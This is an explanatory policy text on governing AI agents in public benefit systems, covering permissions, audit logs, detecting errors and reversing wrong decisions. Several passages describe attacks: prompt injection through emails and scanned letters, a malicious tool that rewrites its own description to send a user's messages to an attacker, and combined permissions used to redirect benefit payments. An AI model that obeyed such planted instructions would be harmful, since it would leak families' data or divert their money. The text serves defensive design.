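An agency can set spending limits most easily from its normal workload. Suppose its agent usually awards 400 claims a day, with a first payment of €200 each, or €80,000 in total. A daily cap of €100,000 leaves room for a busy day and limits a fault to 500 payments of that size. But the same cap would allow five mistaken payments of €20,000, so the agency also needs a limit on each payment.

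When an agent prepares a claim for a parent to sign, the agency's system should store the draft and show it to the parent directly. If the parent sees only the agent's summary, they may approve something different from what the agent submits. The signature should cover the draft's exact contents, so that any later change invalidates the signature.

For the riskiest changes, an agency can require two people to approve. If each misses one error in ten and they work independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the second assumes that the first has checked everything, close to one in ten will still get through. Two officials who rely on the same summary from an agent are not independent, even if neither knows what the other decided.

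### Harmless permissions that combine into harm

An agency could set each permission sensibly and still let an agent do something dangerous by combining them. Suppose one permission lets an agent update the parent's phone number, which saves the parent a form. Another lets it ask for the benefit to be paid into a different bank account, a change the agency confirms by texting a code to the parent's phone. An agent with both permissions could first enter a fraudster's phone number and then request the new account. The code would go to the fraudster, who could confirm the change.

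The agency can prevent this by sending the code to the old number for a week after any change, or by asking the parent to log in with their own credential. But first somebody has to notice the risky combination of permissions. Checking every combination is tedious, since ten permissions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. It is usually quicker for an official to start from a harm, such as a thief redirecting a benefit payment, and check whether any agent could hold all the permissions it would require.

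Leaks often happen when an agent has access to private data, reads text that strangers can write, and can send messages out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent that answers emails about benefit claims could easily have all three abilities, and a stranger's email might then cause it to reply with somebody else's file. Removing one of the abilities prevents this kind of leak. For instance, a state could let the agent send messages only to the claimant's registered address.

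Small actions can also add up. If payments above €1,000 need approval, an agent can make ten payments of €900 without asking anyone. A limit on the weekly total would catch this if the system counts payments across all of a person's agents.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a response to a consultation by the US standards agency NIST, proposes tying an agent's permissions to the purpose a person has declared. An agent with the purpose "claim child benefit" would have no obvious reason to change a phone number. This could block many harmful combinations of actions, but somebody has to decide which actions serve a purpose. For example, a parent with a new phone might well need to update the number to receive messages about the claim.

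### How an attacker took 286,438 identity photos

A theft in Estonia in July 2021 shows how a limit in the receiving system can fail. The state ran a service that let people download the photos from their own identity documents. According to RIA's press release of 28 July 2021, each request should have passed checks involving five subsystems, but one of RIA's applications did not properly check whether a request was valid.

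The attacker already had many names and personal codes. He used them to forge digital certificates, which the application accepted as proof that each person was requesting their own photo. He collected 286,438 photos this way, one query at a time, without breaking into the database that stored them.

The permission was narrow and sensible, since people should be able to get their own photos. It failed because the service did not reliably verify who was asking, so splitting up permissions further would not have helped.

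Simple rate limits might not have helped much either. ERR News' *Hacker downloads close to 300,000 personal ID photos* reports that the requests came through a malware network with 9,000 internet addresses, which works out at about 32 photos per address. A limit of 50 photos per address could therefore have missed much of the theft, and a limit of one photo per person would have missed nearly all of it because each request used a different person's details. An hourly cap on the total number of photos released would have been more useful, although honest users would also have had to wait once it was reached.

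On 16 July the certificate company SK ID Solutions told RIA that queries had risen. RIA detected the mass download and closed the service on 21 July, and the police arrested a suspect two days later. An automatic cap could have slowed the download between 16 and 21 July while staff investigated.

Estonia's practice of keeping records in separate databases limited the loss. The attacker got photos but no other document data, and nobody could use a photo, name and personal code to log in to a state service or sign anything. But the same infrastructure also contained the flaw, which RIA said had been there for several years. RIA (2021) described the service as old. When a government opens an old service to agents, it should retest the service's checks rather than assume they are sound because no incident has been known for years.

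Earlier that month RIA had closed another database on the state portal. RIA's *Data on more than 300,000 people were available on the state portal* (2021) reports that company representatives using its access-rights management system could see the names, personal codes and workplaces of 336,733 people. RIA had no evidence that this was connected to the photo theft, and names and personal codes are also available from several Estonian registers. Still, the two incidents show how access can combine, because a list of names and codes that does little harm by itself was enough to collect people's photos through the flawed photo service.

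### What European and Estonian law allows

An agency also has to know which decisions it may leave to software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, as a refusal of child benefit does. The most useful exception for government applies when a law authorises the automated decision and protects the person's rights and interests. Automated benefit decisions are therefore possible in the EU, but a legislature usually has to act first.

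An agency cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an official click "approve". European data protection authorities expect the official to consider the relevant facts and to have the power to change the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. If officials nearly always follow an agent's recommendation to refuse a claim, a court might treat the recommendation as an automated decision too.

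The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, with exceptions for some narrow or preparatory tasks. An agency that uses a high-risk system must keep the system's logs, tell claimants that it is using the system, and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. It must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

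The two laws don't cover the same software. The AI Act excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so Estonia's automatic family benefit probably falls outside it. Article 22 applies to automated decisions whether or not they use AI.

Estonia has authorised automated decisions in laws on particular subjects. The Taxation Act, for example, lets the tax authority issue some administrative decisions without an official's direct involvement. That permission does not extend to other agencies with equally good databases. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows full automation only where a specific law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. Under such a rule, software could check a child's age, but perhaps not decide which of two separated parents mainly looks after the child.

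These rules are good evidence that law can limit agents independently of infrastructure, but they mostly limit the agency's agent. Article 22 does not stop a parent's agent from submitting a claim, so the identity system and the available interfaces will often matter more for citizens' agents.

### Whether human approval works

Requiring a person to approve is only useful if the person can catch mistakes and does, and there is some reason to doubt that this happens. In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. A review of earlier studies found that doctors in hospitals overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

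High approval rates do not prove that reviewers were careless. If 99% of an agent's recommendations are correct, even a perfect reviewer will change only 1%. Likewise, many of the drug alerts that doctors dismissed were probably unimportant. Research on officials is also more mixed than the approval rates suggest. In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow the algorithm when its advice matched a stereotype, but a later experiment did not confirm this.

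An agency can test its reviewers by mixing 50 drafts with known errors in with the genuine ones and counting how many the reviewers catch, while making sure that no test draft reaches a claimant. If they catch 45, their approval is a safeguard, but if they catch only ten, the agency has little reason to rely on it.

How well an official can check an agent's drafts depends heavily on workload. An official who has to approve 400 drafts in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. If software can safely and lawfully award the 360 simplest claims, the official has more than ten minutes for each of the other 40. Requiring approval less often may therefore make it more effective. The official also needs to see the original evidence beside the agent's draft, and must be able to reject the draft without explaining a missed target.

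People can supervise an agent without approving every step. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it work without step-by-step approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from checking everything to watching for problems. This can work well for programming, where people can usually restore an earlier version of the code. It is riskier when an agent can refuse someone a benefit, because correcting the decision later may not repair the harm.

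Approval can also fail if the action changes after a person approves it. SmarterArticles describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a malicious tool changed its own description and tricked an agent into sending a user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker. The user had already approved the tool that the agent used to send them, so approving each tool once was not enough. For important steps, a person should approve the exact action, including the recipient and the amount.

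### Permissions for the child benefit claim

An agency could use the table below as a starting point. It assumes the law lets software award a claim when the records are complete and the rules leave no room for judgement, but requires an official to decide any refusal. Unlike GovStack's rule for welfare grants, the table doesn't require a person to review every award, so the agency must be able to recover a mistaken payment and should regularly check a sample of awards.

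The bank account has the tightest controls because one false entry could redirect every later payment. The table groups the parent's phone number with the bank account for the same reason. These controls will annoy some parents, especially those who want an agent because they struggle with websites. A human representative or an official at a counter could help them update either one.

| Action | Who may take it | Limit in the receiving system | Human approval |
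|---|---|---|---|
| Read the family's address and the birth record | Either agent | Only this family's records, and only until the agency decides the claim | The parent's mandate for the parent's agent; none for the agency's agent if the law permits the query |
| Prepare a claim | Parent's agent | The draft has no legal effect and expires after 30 days | None |
| Submit the claim | Parent's agent | One claim per child; repeating the request does not create a second | The parent confirms any fact that no register contains |
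| Answer the agency's questions | Parent's agent | Only questions about this claim | The parent confirms any new fact |
| Change the phone number or bank account | Neither agent | A separate service alerts the parent at the old contact details and waits three days | The parent confirms with their own credential |
| Award the claim | Agency's agent | Only if the records agree and the case needs no judgement | None for each award; officials check a random sample |
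| Refuse or reduce the benefit | Agency's agent may only draft | The system accepts the decision only with an official's credential | An official reads the evidence and decides |
| Pay | Agency's agent | The amount must match the award and stay within the limits per payment and per day | Two officials approve any payment above a limit |

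## Recording what agents do and finding errors

An agent can stay within every limit an agency sets and still enter the wrong date of birth on a claim. To find the mistake and trace its cause, the agency needs an audit log, which is a protected record of who did what, when and under which authority. RIA has made this traceability a principle of Reason Reserve. Estonia already has parts of such a record in X-Road's message logs and in a public tool called the data tracker, but neither was designed for software that chooses its own next step.

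### The record of a single action

When Anna's agent submitted her child benefit claim on 12 March, Belmora's benefit agency could have recorded this:

| Field | Entry for Anna's claim | What it helps to establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Anna, by her personal code | Whose claim it was |
| Mandate | The mandate she signed on 1 March | Whether the agent had authority at that moment |
| Agent and model version | Her agent code, the product's name, and the versions of its software and AI model | Which other claims may have the same fault |
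| Data read | The address that the population register returned on 3 March | Whether the agent started from correct facts |
| Request sent | The exact claim, with the time it arrived | What the agent asked for |
| Reply | The receipt and claim number | Whether the claim arrived, and whether a second one is a duplicate |
| Approval | Anna's confirmation that the child lives with her, with the text she saw | What a person agreed to |

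Suppose the claim contains Anna's old address. If the register returned the old address on 3 March, the register may have been out of date. If it returned the new one, the agent made the mistake. If Anna moved on 8 March, the register and the agent were both right on 3 March, but the agent should have checked again before submitting. Without the "data read" entry, an official would see only a wrong address and probably blame the agent in all three cases.

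The agency can fill in most of these fields from its own systems. For a parent's agent, it has to rely on the developer to report the model version, and a developer may switch to a new model without telling anyone. For its own agent, the agency can also keep the instructions and documents that the model received, so that officials can run the case again. The result may differ, because AI models do not always give the same answer to the same input, but a fault that recurs in eight runs out of ten is much easier to fix than one that nobody can reproduce.

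### What X-Road's logs prove

By default, every organisation's X-Road gateway keeps a signed copy of each request and reply. If the benefit agency denies asking for a family's address, the population register can produce the request with the agency's signature on it, and the agency can likewise produce the reply if the register denies sending a particular address. NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7* notes that organisations can use these logs as evidence in court.

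NIIS's *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road* explains that a gateway normally timestamps new messages in batches, once a minute, and can keep exchanging messages for up to four hours if timestamping fails. These timestamps are precise enough to show that a claim arrived before a deadline, but not to show the order of 20 requests that an agent sent within ten seconds. To establish that order, an investigator would also need the agency's own application logs.

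The most important thing missing from the log is why the agent acted. Suppose the log shows that the agency requested the address of a family that had never claimed anything. The agent may have mistyped a personal code, followed an instruction hidden in a scanned letter, or had a good reason to check whether two families lived together. The signed request looks the same in each case. An investigator needs to know what the agent had read just before the request, and much of that never passed through X-Road. The agent's own explanation is worth keeping as a clue, but the model produces it the same way as any other text, and it may not describe what led to the request.

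It is hard to tell from these logs who has looked at one family's records. NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained* says that a busy service may run on several gateways, each with its own log, and an administrator has to collect and combine the entries by hand. The logs also leave out everyone who reached the records another way, such as through the register's own screens. NIIS concluded that people would need a separate system to see how the state uses their data.

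### The data tracker

Estonia has had a data tracker since 2017. Residents can log in to the state portal, or now its app, and see which public bodies have viewed their data and when. RIA's *Data tracker* explains that each database's owner has to build its own connection to the tool, following RIA's specification. Owners also get an application for checking queries made inside their own organisation.

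Most database owners have not joined the tracker. According to *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* (Tähismaa, 2026), it covers only 22 of the more than 300 databases that a new bill would require to connect. The government approved the bill on 26 November 2026 and sent it to parliament. It would let people see each query for three years and give the last databases until the end of 2030 to connect, although the government expects most to do so within the next year. That seems optimistic, since only 22 joined in nine years, but joining was voluntary. Owners could have connected throughout that period because X-Road and the specification were available, but they had no legal duty to do so.

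The bill would also make the body that sends a query responsible for reporting it to the tracker, because that body knows best which public task the query served. This should produce better explanations, but an agency with a badly behaved agent would be reporting on itself. The register's operator should therefore compare the number of queries it received with the number the agency reported.

Daily Baltic reports that justice and digital affairs minister Liisa Pakosta said the tracker had helped to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. Two cases from 2024 resemble what a runaway agent might do. In Andmekaitse Inspektsioon's *Noomitus ja menetluse lõpetamise teade* (2024), Estonia's data protection authority reprimanded a private individual over about 189,000 land register queries, most of them made between 28 February and 4 March. That is roughly 31,500 a day, or one every three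 seconds. Andmekaitse Inspektsioon's *Noomitus ja menetluse lõpetamise teade isikuandmete kaitse asjas* (2024) deals with more than 100,000 further queries between 24 and 27 June. Somebody had written a program that took personal codes from the business register and looked up the property each person owned.

Anyone in Estonia may look up who owns a piece of land, so a single query was generally lawful. The authority decided that the mass download was unlawful because it went far beyond personal use and had no legal basis. It advised people who want to improve their programming skills to find a test environment or learn the rules first. An agent could break the law in the same way, through a long series of steps that each look acceptable.

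Each query left an entry in somebody's tracker, and the authority investigated after people contacted it. This worked because there were so many queries. If one affected person in 10,000 notices a strange entry and complains, 100,000 queries will produce about ten complaints. An agent that wrongly opens 50 files would have about a 0.5% chance of producing even one complaint.

The tracker is a weaker check on agents than on officials for other reasons too. The University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, an outline for student research, says that people cannot see exactly which fields were queried, or whether a system or a particular employee made the query. It also says that the reasons for a query are missing, whereas Tähismaa says the tracker shows its purpose. The amount of detail may differ between databases or have improved since. Either way,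 a parent who sees that the benefit agency read the family's address cannot tell that an agent did it, or that the agent then miscalculated the benefit.

Much of the tracker's value comes from deterrence, which does not work on software. Maarja Kirss of the data protection authority, interviewed in Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, gives the example of a doctor who looks up a neighbour's medical records. The penalty is typically no more than €100, but doctors who know that the neighbour can see the lookup are less likely to do it. An AI agent has no reputation to lose, but the agency that runs it does, so the deterrent has to work on the people who decide what the agent may query.

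The Estonian government has shown that it can make tracking a condition of access. Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies' access to enforcement register* (2026) reports that the police and the Internal Security Service missed a 1 October deadline to connect their systems to the tracker. Later that month, the justice ministry had their access to the enforcement register closed until their software is ready. They use the register to request bank data, so investigators lost a tool they use in criminal cases. An agency could apply the same rule to AI agents and refuse access to any that do not supply a complete record.

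A query can be visible and still be unlawful. Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026) describes how Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit obtained bank statements through the same register without an adequate legal basis. An inspection uncovered the problem. Few account holders could have judged from a list of queries whether the unit had the necessary powers.

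### How errors come to light

Complaints cost an agency little and sometimes reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but they are a poor measure of how often an agent is wrong. A family underpaid by €50 may not know the correct amount, and a family overpaid by €50 has little reason to mention it. People also can't complain about something they don't know has happened, such as Telangana's unannounced cancellations of food cards or the AI model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

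Agencies can also reconcile registries by comparing records that should agree. A benefit agency might list every birth from three months ago with no award or refusal, every child with two awards, and every payment for a child who is not in the population register. Software can run these checks on every case each night. The checks show that two records disagree, but not which one is wrong.

Well-connected states have fewer independent records to compare. In states such as Estonia, where agencies must reuse data that the state already holds, a benefit agency's copy of an address comes from the population register and will match it even if the family moved out years ago. Asking people for the same fact twice is a nuisance, but it creates an independent record to check against the first. To find outdated addresses, an Estonian agency needs other evidence, such as returned letters or a sample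 of phone calls to parents.

Automatic alarms work best for sudden changes, such as a thousand queries in an hour from a system that normally sends 50. They are worse at spotting a single wrong decision. Suppose an agent decides 400 claims a day and gets two wrong. An alarm that catches half the errors but also flags 2% of the correct decisions will produce about nine alerts a day, only one of them genuine. Officials can cope with nine, but if the agent decided 40,000 claims a day at the same error rates, they would get about 900 and might start to dismiss them unread.

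### How many cases to review

Random review is the only one of these methods that gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent is wrong, because every decision has the same chance of selection. If 0.5% of decisions are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all right is 0.995^*n*, which falls below 5% at 598 decisions. Officials who review 40 cases a day therefore need 15 working days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

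The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, for an agent that decides 400 claims a day.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Working days at 40 a day | Wrong decisions made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 | 40 |
| 2% | 149 | 4 | 32 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 | 30 |

The last column hardly changes because officials review a tenth of all decisions. Once the agent has made about 30 errors, the reviewed cases include about three of them on average, which gives officials a 95% chance of having seen at least one. An agency that wants to find the problem after 15 errors has to review twice as many cases a day, however rare the errors are. Whether 30 errors is acceptable depends on how hard they are to correct, and errors usually get harder to correct with time.

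The calculation assumes that a reviewer who opens a wrong decision recognises it. If reviewers miss half the errors, they need 1,197 cases, or 30 days. If they see only the agent's summary, they may never find some errors. Suppose a scanned letter gives the birth date as 7 January and the agent reads it as 1 January. Its summary will show 1 January, the award will match the summary, and the reviewer will approve it. Reviewing more summaries would not reveal the error. At least some reviewers should work out the answer from the original documents before they see the agent's.

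Agencies can also find errors faster by sampling some groups of cases separately. If the 0.5% of decisions that are wrong all involve a foreign birth certificate, and such cases make up 2% of the total, then a quarter of the decisions in that group are wrong. Reviewing 11 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing an error, and the agent handles eight such cases a day. The agency has to suspect the right group first, so it still needs the general sample to find problems it has not thought of.

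### What fuller logs cost in privacy

A log that lets officials reconstruct everything an agent did also contains copies of much of what it read. For a benefit claim, these could include medical letters, custody papers and the address of somebody hiding from a former partner. Plantera reports that hackers stole the details of about 750,000 people, more than half of Estonia's population, through a flaw in pharmacy software. An agency that keeps a copy of every document its agent opens would create another attractive target for hackers.

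With full logging, X-Road's gateway keeps the contents of each message. It stores them unencrypted unless an administrator switches encryption on, according to *X-Road Security Architecture* (2025), the software's security specification. With metadata logging, the gateway keeps only details such as which organisation called which service. This protects the family's privacy, but NIIS warns that nobody can verify such records afterwards or use them as evidence. An organisation can choose a different setting for each of its connected systems, so it could keep full logs for benefit claims and only metadata for routine lookups.

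Encryption deals with part of the problem, because a thief who copies the log cannot read it without the key. Agencies can also separate the contents from the basic facts of each action, require two officials to open the contents, and record every time they do. The agent itself should have no access to the contents, because a hidden instruction in one letter could otherwise lead it to the documents from every earlier case.

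How long to keep the contents is harder to decide. If the agency deletes them after six months, there is less to steal. But if a parent finds a puzzling entry in the data tracker two years later, the agency could confirm only that its agent had read the family's record, not what the agent saw or whether it used the information correctly.

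## Undoing an agent's actions

An agency that finds a wrong decision in its log still has to reverse it, and by then the decision may have had effects in several places. Suppose Marta and Jonas have separated and their daughter lives with Marta, at an address that a court has kept from Jonas. Jonas pays maintenance, believes this entitles him to child benefit, and sends a claim with his copy of the custody order. The agency's AI agent misreads the scanned order, treats the case as simple and awards him €200 a month. Eleven weeks later, after three payments, an official reviewing a random sample finds the mistake.

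Four things may need reversing:

- The entry in the agency's database, which names Jonas as the person entitled to the benefit.
- The copies in other registries. Because of the award, the tax office has raised his tax allowance and the housing office has raised his rent subsidy.
- The money, which comes to €600 so far.
- The legal decision. Jonas has relied on it by signing a lease on a larger flat.

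Correcting the database entry takes a minute, but the tax and housing offices would go on using their copies, and Jonas would still have the €600 and a valid decision saying he was entitled to it. The repair may still look complete on the agency's own screens.

### Why backups and logs are not enough

Restoring a backup works well when an agent has damaged a single database and staff notice within minutes, but it rarely helps after eleven weeks. If the agency makes 400 decisions a day, restoring the database to its state on the morning of the award would also erase about 22,000 later decisions, nearly all of them correct.

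It also would not change anything at the tax office. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction*, a guide for software developers, advises that an operation spanning several data stores must be reliably undone in every one. In a state with connected registries, those stores belong to different agencies. Usually nobody can order all the agencies to restore their data to the same earlier moment, and each would lose unrelated work if it did.

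X-Road's signed logs could prove that the benefit agency told the tax office about the award, but they wouldn't change the tax office's record. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, compares several recovery systems and finds that a local log can't by itself guarantee what happens in outside systems. Replaying the log can make matters worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns that software can duplicate irreversible actions when it replays its earlier steps after a restart. If one of those steps was a payment, Jonas might get another €200.

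Staff still need the log to find out what to reverse. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that when they discover a bad record, they can list everything that followed from it. Only 27 of the 435 works that the survey coded offered any way to roll back an agent's actions.

### The saga method

Databases usually group related changes into one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. The database may lock the records involved while the transaction runs. This works for a bank transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but a benefit claim can take three weeks, which is too long to keep a family's records locked.

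In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into short steps, which they called a saga. Each step (T) takes effect immediately and has a compensating action (C), a new action that offsets it. If the saga fails after step *k*, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

A traveller's booking system might reserve a flight, then a hotel, and then find no rental car. It would cancel the hotel and then the flight. The bookings stay on record, and cancelling one may incur a fee. Keeping the full history is an advantage for public records because an auditor can see both the mistake and the correction.

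Compensating actions can fail too. If the tax office's system is down when the correction arrives, the benefit agency has to send it again, and the tax office's system must apply the correction only once, even if it receives it more than once.

In Jonas's case, the saga would look like this:

| Step the agent took | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: record the award | An official withdraws it, and the old entry stays in the database, marked as withdrawn | Losses that Jonas suffered because he relied on it |
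| T₂: notify the tax and housing offices | The agency sends both a correction, and each recalculates | Tax relief and rent subsidy he has already received |
| T₃: send Jonas an award letter that includes his daughter's address | None | Jonas knows where Marta lives |
| T₄: pay €200 a month | The agency stops further payments and asks for €600 back | Whatever he cannot or need not repay |

Once the letter has been sent, the agency can warn Marta and help her to move, but it cannot make Jonas forget the address. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classifies actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for non-compensable ones. Under that rule, the agent would have needed explicit authorisation to send the letter. The agency could also have left the address out, since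 Jonas did not need it, or held the letter until someone had checked the award.

Officials should warn Marta first because she may be in danger. Then they can suspend the next payment, withdraw the award, send the corrections and ask Jonas to repay the money. The saga's reverse order would start by recovering the money, but Jonas is entitled to it until an official withdraws the award. Officials also owe Marta the benefit she should have received, whether or not Jonas repays his.

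The timing also differs. Garcia-Molina and Salem were mainly concerned with transactions that fail while still running. Here, all four of the agent's steps succeeded, and the saga ended long before anyone knew the award was wrong. The agency must therefore keep the compensating actions ready for months or years after a case closes, and others will have acted on the results in the meantime. For example, if the housing office runs its own agent, that agent may already have used the award to offer Jonas a bigger flat.

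AI agents make sagas harder to design because they choose their steps as they go. A programmer who writes a fixed sequence of steps can also write a compensation for each one, but nobody knows in advance which services an agent will call. SagaLLM (2025) has a language model generate the compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on prompts to work out what information those actions need, because a model can get this wrong.

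Agencies can mostly avoid the problem, because an agent can change official records only through services that agencies have built. An agency that builds a service for awarding a benefit can build one for withdrawing it at the same time. But the agent that made the award should not automatically be allowed to use the withdrawal service. An agent that misread one custody order could misread another while trying to correct its mistake, and withdraw the benefit from the wrong parent. *Agent libOS* similarly treats any compensating action as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation.

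### Withdrawing a decision that somebody has relied on

In Estonia, for example, legal work remains after the technical repair. Under the Riigikogu's *Administrative Procedure Act* (2001), a decision generally remains valid until an authority repeals it, it expires, or its effects are complete. Until then, it binds other authorities as well as the person concerned. Deleting Jonas's database entry would therefore not end his entitlement. An official would have to issue a separate decision repealing the award. The agency can skip this procedure only to correct spelling mistakes and other obvious slips that do not affect the decision's content.

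The official must consider the consequences for Jonas and how much time has passed. Because the award was unlawful from the start, the official may repeal it retroactively or only for the future. But if Jonas spent the money or changed his way of life because he trusted the award, the official must weigh his interest in keeping it against the public interest in repealing it. If his interest is greater, the award stays. If the public interest is greater, the official can repeal it, but the state must compensate him for the financial loss his trust caused, which might include the cost of getting out of his lease.

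Jonas loses this protection if he knew or should have known that the award was unlawful, or if he got it by giving false or incomplete information. He enclosed the custody order and hid nothing, so the argument would be about whether he should have realised that the order ruled him out.

He also has no protection while the period for challenging the award in court is still running, normally 30 days, so early detection matters legally as well as practically. An agency that takes 15 working days (three weeks) to notice a fault, as in the earlier review example, then has just over a week to find and repeal its oldest wrong awards before the families who received them can start to rely on them.

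An agency could try to keep more time by adding a condition to every award that lets it repeal the award later, because that also removes the protection. The Act allows such a condition only if legislation provides for it, the agency could not otherwise make the decision, or the agency has discretion over the outcome. A routine child benefit award involves no discretion, so the agency would probably need new legislation. Parliament should hesitate to pass it, because the condition would make families pay for an agent's mistakes instead of the agency.

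Wrong refusals are legally simpler to undo than wrong awards, because the agency may repeal a refusal retroactively in the parent's favour and pay the arrears, and nobody has to repay anything. Arrears can arrive too late to help, however, so an agency that is unsure how reliable its agent is may be wrong to treat refusals as the safer mistake.

### Getting money back

If an Estonian agency repeals an award retroactively, it recovers the money under the private-law rules on unjust enrichment. Those rules may protect someone who spent the money in good faith. After a repeal, the agency would therefore have only a legal claim against Jonas for the €600, and it may not get the money back.

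Instant payments leave an agency very little time to avoid this position. In the euro area, an instant transfer reaches the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. Under EU law, a payer generally cannot revoke a payment order once their bank has received it. The payer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the recipient usually has to agree. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the recipient's name matches the account before they send a transfer. That check would catch a mistyped account number, but it would not have stopped the payments to Jonas, because the account was his.

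The agency can keep control of a payment by holding it in its own system before instructing the bank. A hold of a few days after the award does no harm when a benefit is paid on a fixed day each month. But a parent with no food in the house can't wait for a review, so for emergency grants a low limit on the amount is a better safeguard than a delay.

### How many wrong decisions build up

The number of reversals an agency should prepare for depends on how quickly it finds a fault. On average:

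wrong decisions outstanding = decisions per day × error rate × days to detection

If 0.5% of decisions are wrong and each error takes 15 days to detect, an agency that makes 500 decisions a day will have about 38 undetected errors at any time (500 × 0.005 × 15 = 37.5), and one that makes 20,000 a day will have 1,500.

Reversing a decision takes more work when other registries have copied it. If three other registries copied each decision, staff have about 113 copies to correct in the smaller agency and 4,500 in the larger one, in addition to the original entries. If reversing one decision takes an official two hours, the smaller agency needs about 75 hours, or two weeks of one official's time, and the larger one needs 3,000 hours, or nearly two years.

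The 15-day figure is based on 40 reviews a day. If the larger agency reviewed 600 a day, its officials would probably see an error on the first day, when about 100 wrong decisions were outstanding.

But the agent keeps making wrong decisions after someone sees the first error, until somebody recognises that the error is part of a pattern, persuades a manager and switches the agent off. The formula should therefore count the days until the agent stops. If the smaller agency took two and a half years, or about 625 working days, to stop its agent, it would have about 1,560 wrong decisions to reverse. The larger agency, which makes 40 times as many decisions, would have fewer to reverse if it stopped its agent after 15 days.

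### Robodebt

Australia's government took longer than that to stop Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits. Robodebt used fixed rules, not an AI agent, but it is the clearest case of what can happen when a government automates decisions using an existing data link.

Centrelink, Australia's welfare service, had long compared the incomes people reported with records from the tax office. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces parts of the official inquiry's report, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. A difference between the two records was only a reason to investigate.

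Information Age reports that the government aimed to make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as the department usually made in a year, by fully automating the process and removing people from it. A pilot began in early 2015, according to Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink. By the weeks before Christmas 2016, the scheme had grown from a limited release of automated notices to more than 20,000 a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ, which is about 50 times the earlier rate.

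Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the software took income from the tax records and spread it evenly over a longer period. For example, a student might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then stopped working and claimed a student benefit. She earned nothing while claiming, but the software would spread the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. She would then appear to have hidden A$1,000 each time she reported no earnings.

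Mistakes of this kind were predictable because many people on benefits do casual work or work for only part of the year. In 2014, nearly 40% of casual workers did not work the same hours each week and about 53% had pay that varied, according to official statistics cited in an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who advised the inquiry.

When the software found a difference, the person had to explain it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not, the government decided they owed a debt. It collected the money by cutting their later benefits, taking their tax refunds and money from their bank accounts, and sending debt collectors.

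The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the inquiry's account of how this happened. In late 2014, a department's own lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A paper for ministers in February 2015 mentioned that legislation would be needed. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards left out averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. The package that included Robodebt was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

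When people appealed, a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt, but each ruling corrected only that person's debt, and the software kept producing others. The inquiry concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The government did not stop it until November 2019.

By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. That money was the easiest part to reverse. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), by the time the government settled a class action, it had refunded A$707.9 million and promised to refund the rest and withdraw the debts. It also paid A$112 million under the settlement, mainly because people had gone without their money for years.

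Documents from the inquiry led to a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 without further evidence or ask for an individual assessment. Under an individual assessment, compensation is capped at A$20,000 for distress caused by financial loss and A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.

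The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure is close to the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in withdrawn debts, so it may include money that people never owed. The settlements cost about A$660 million, not counting the expense of finding and refunding 381,000 people.

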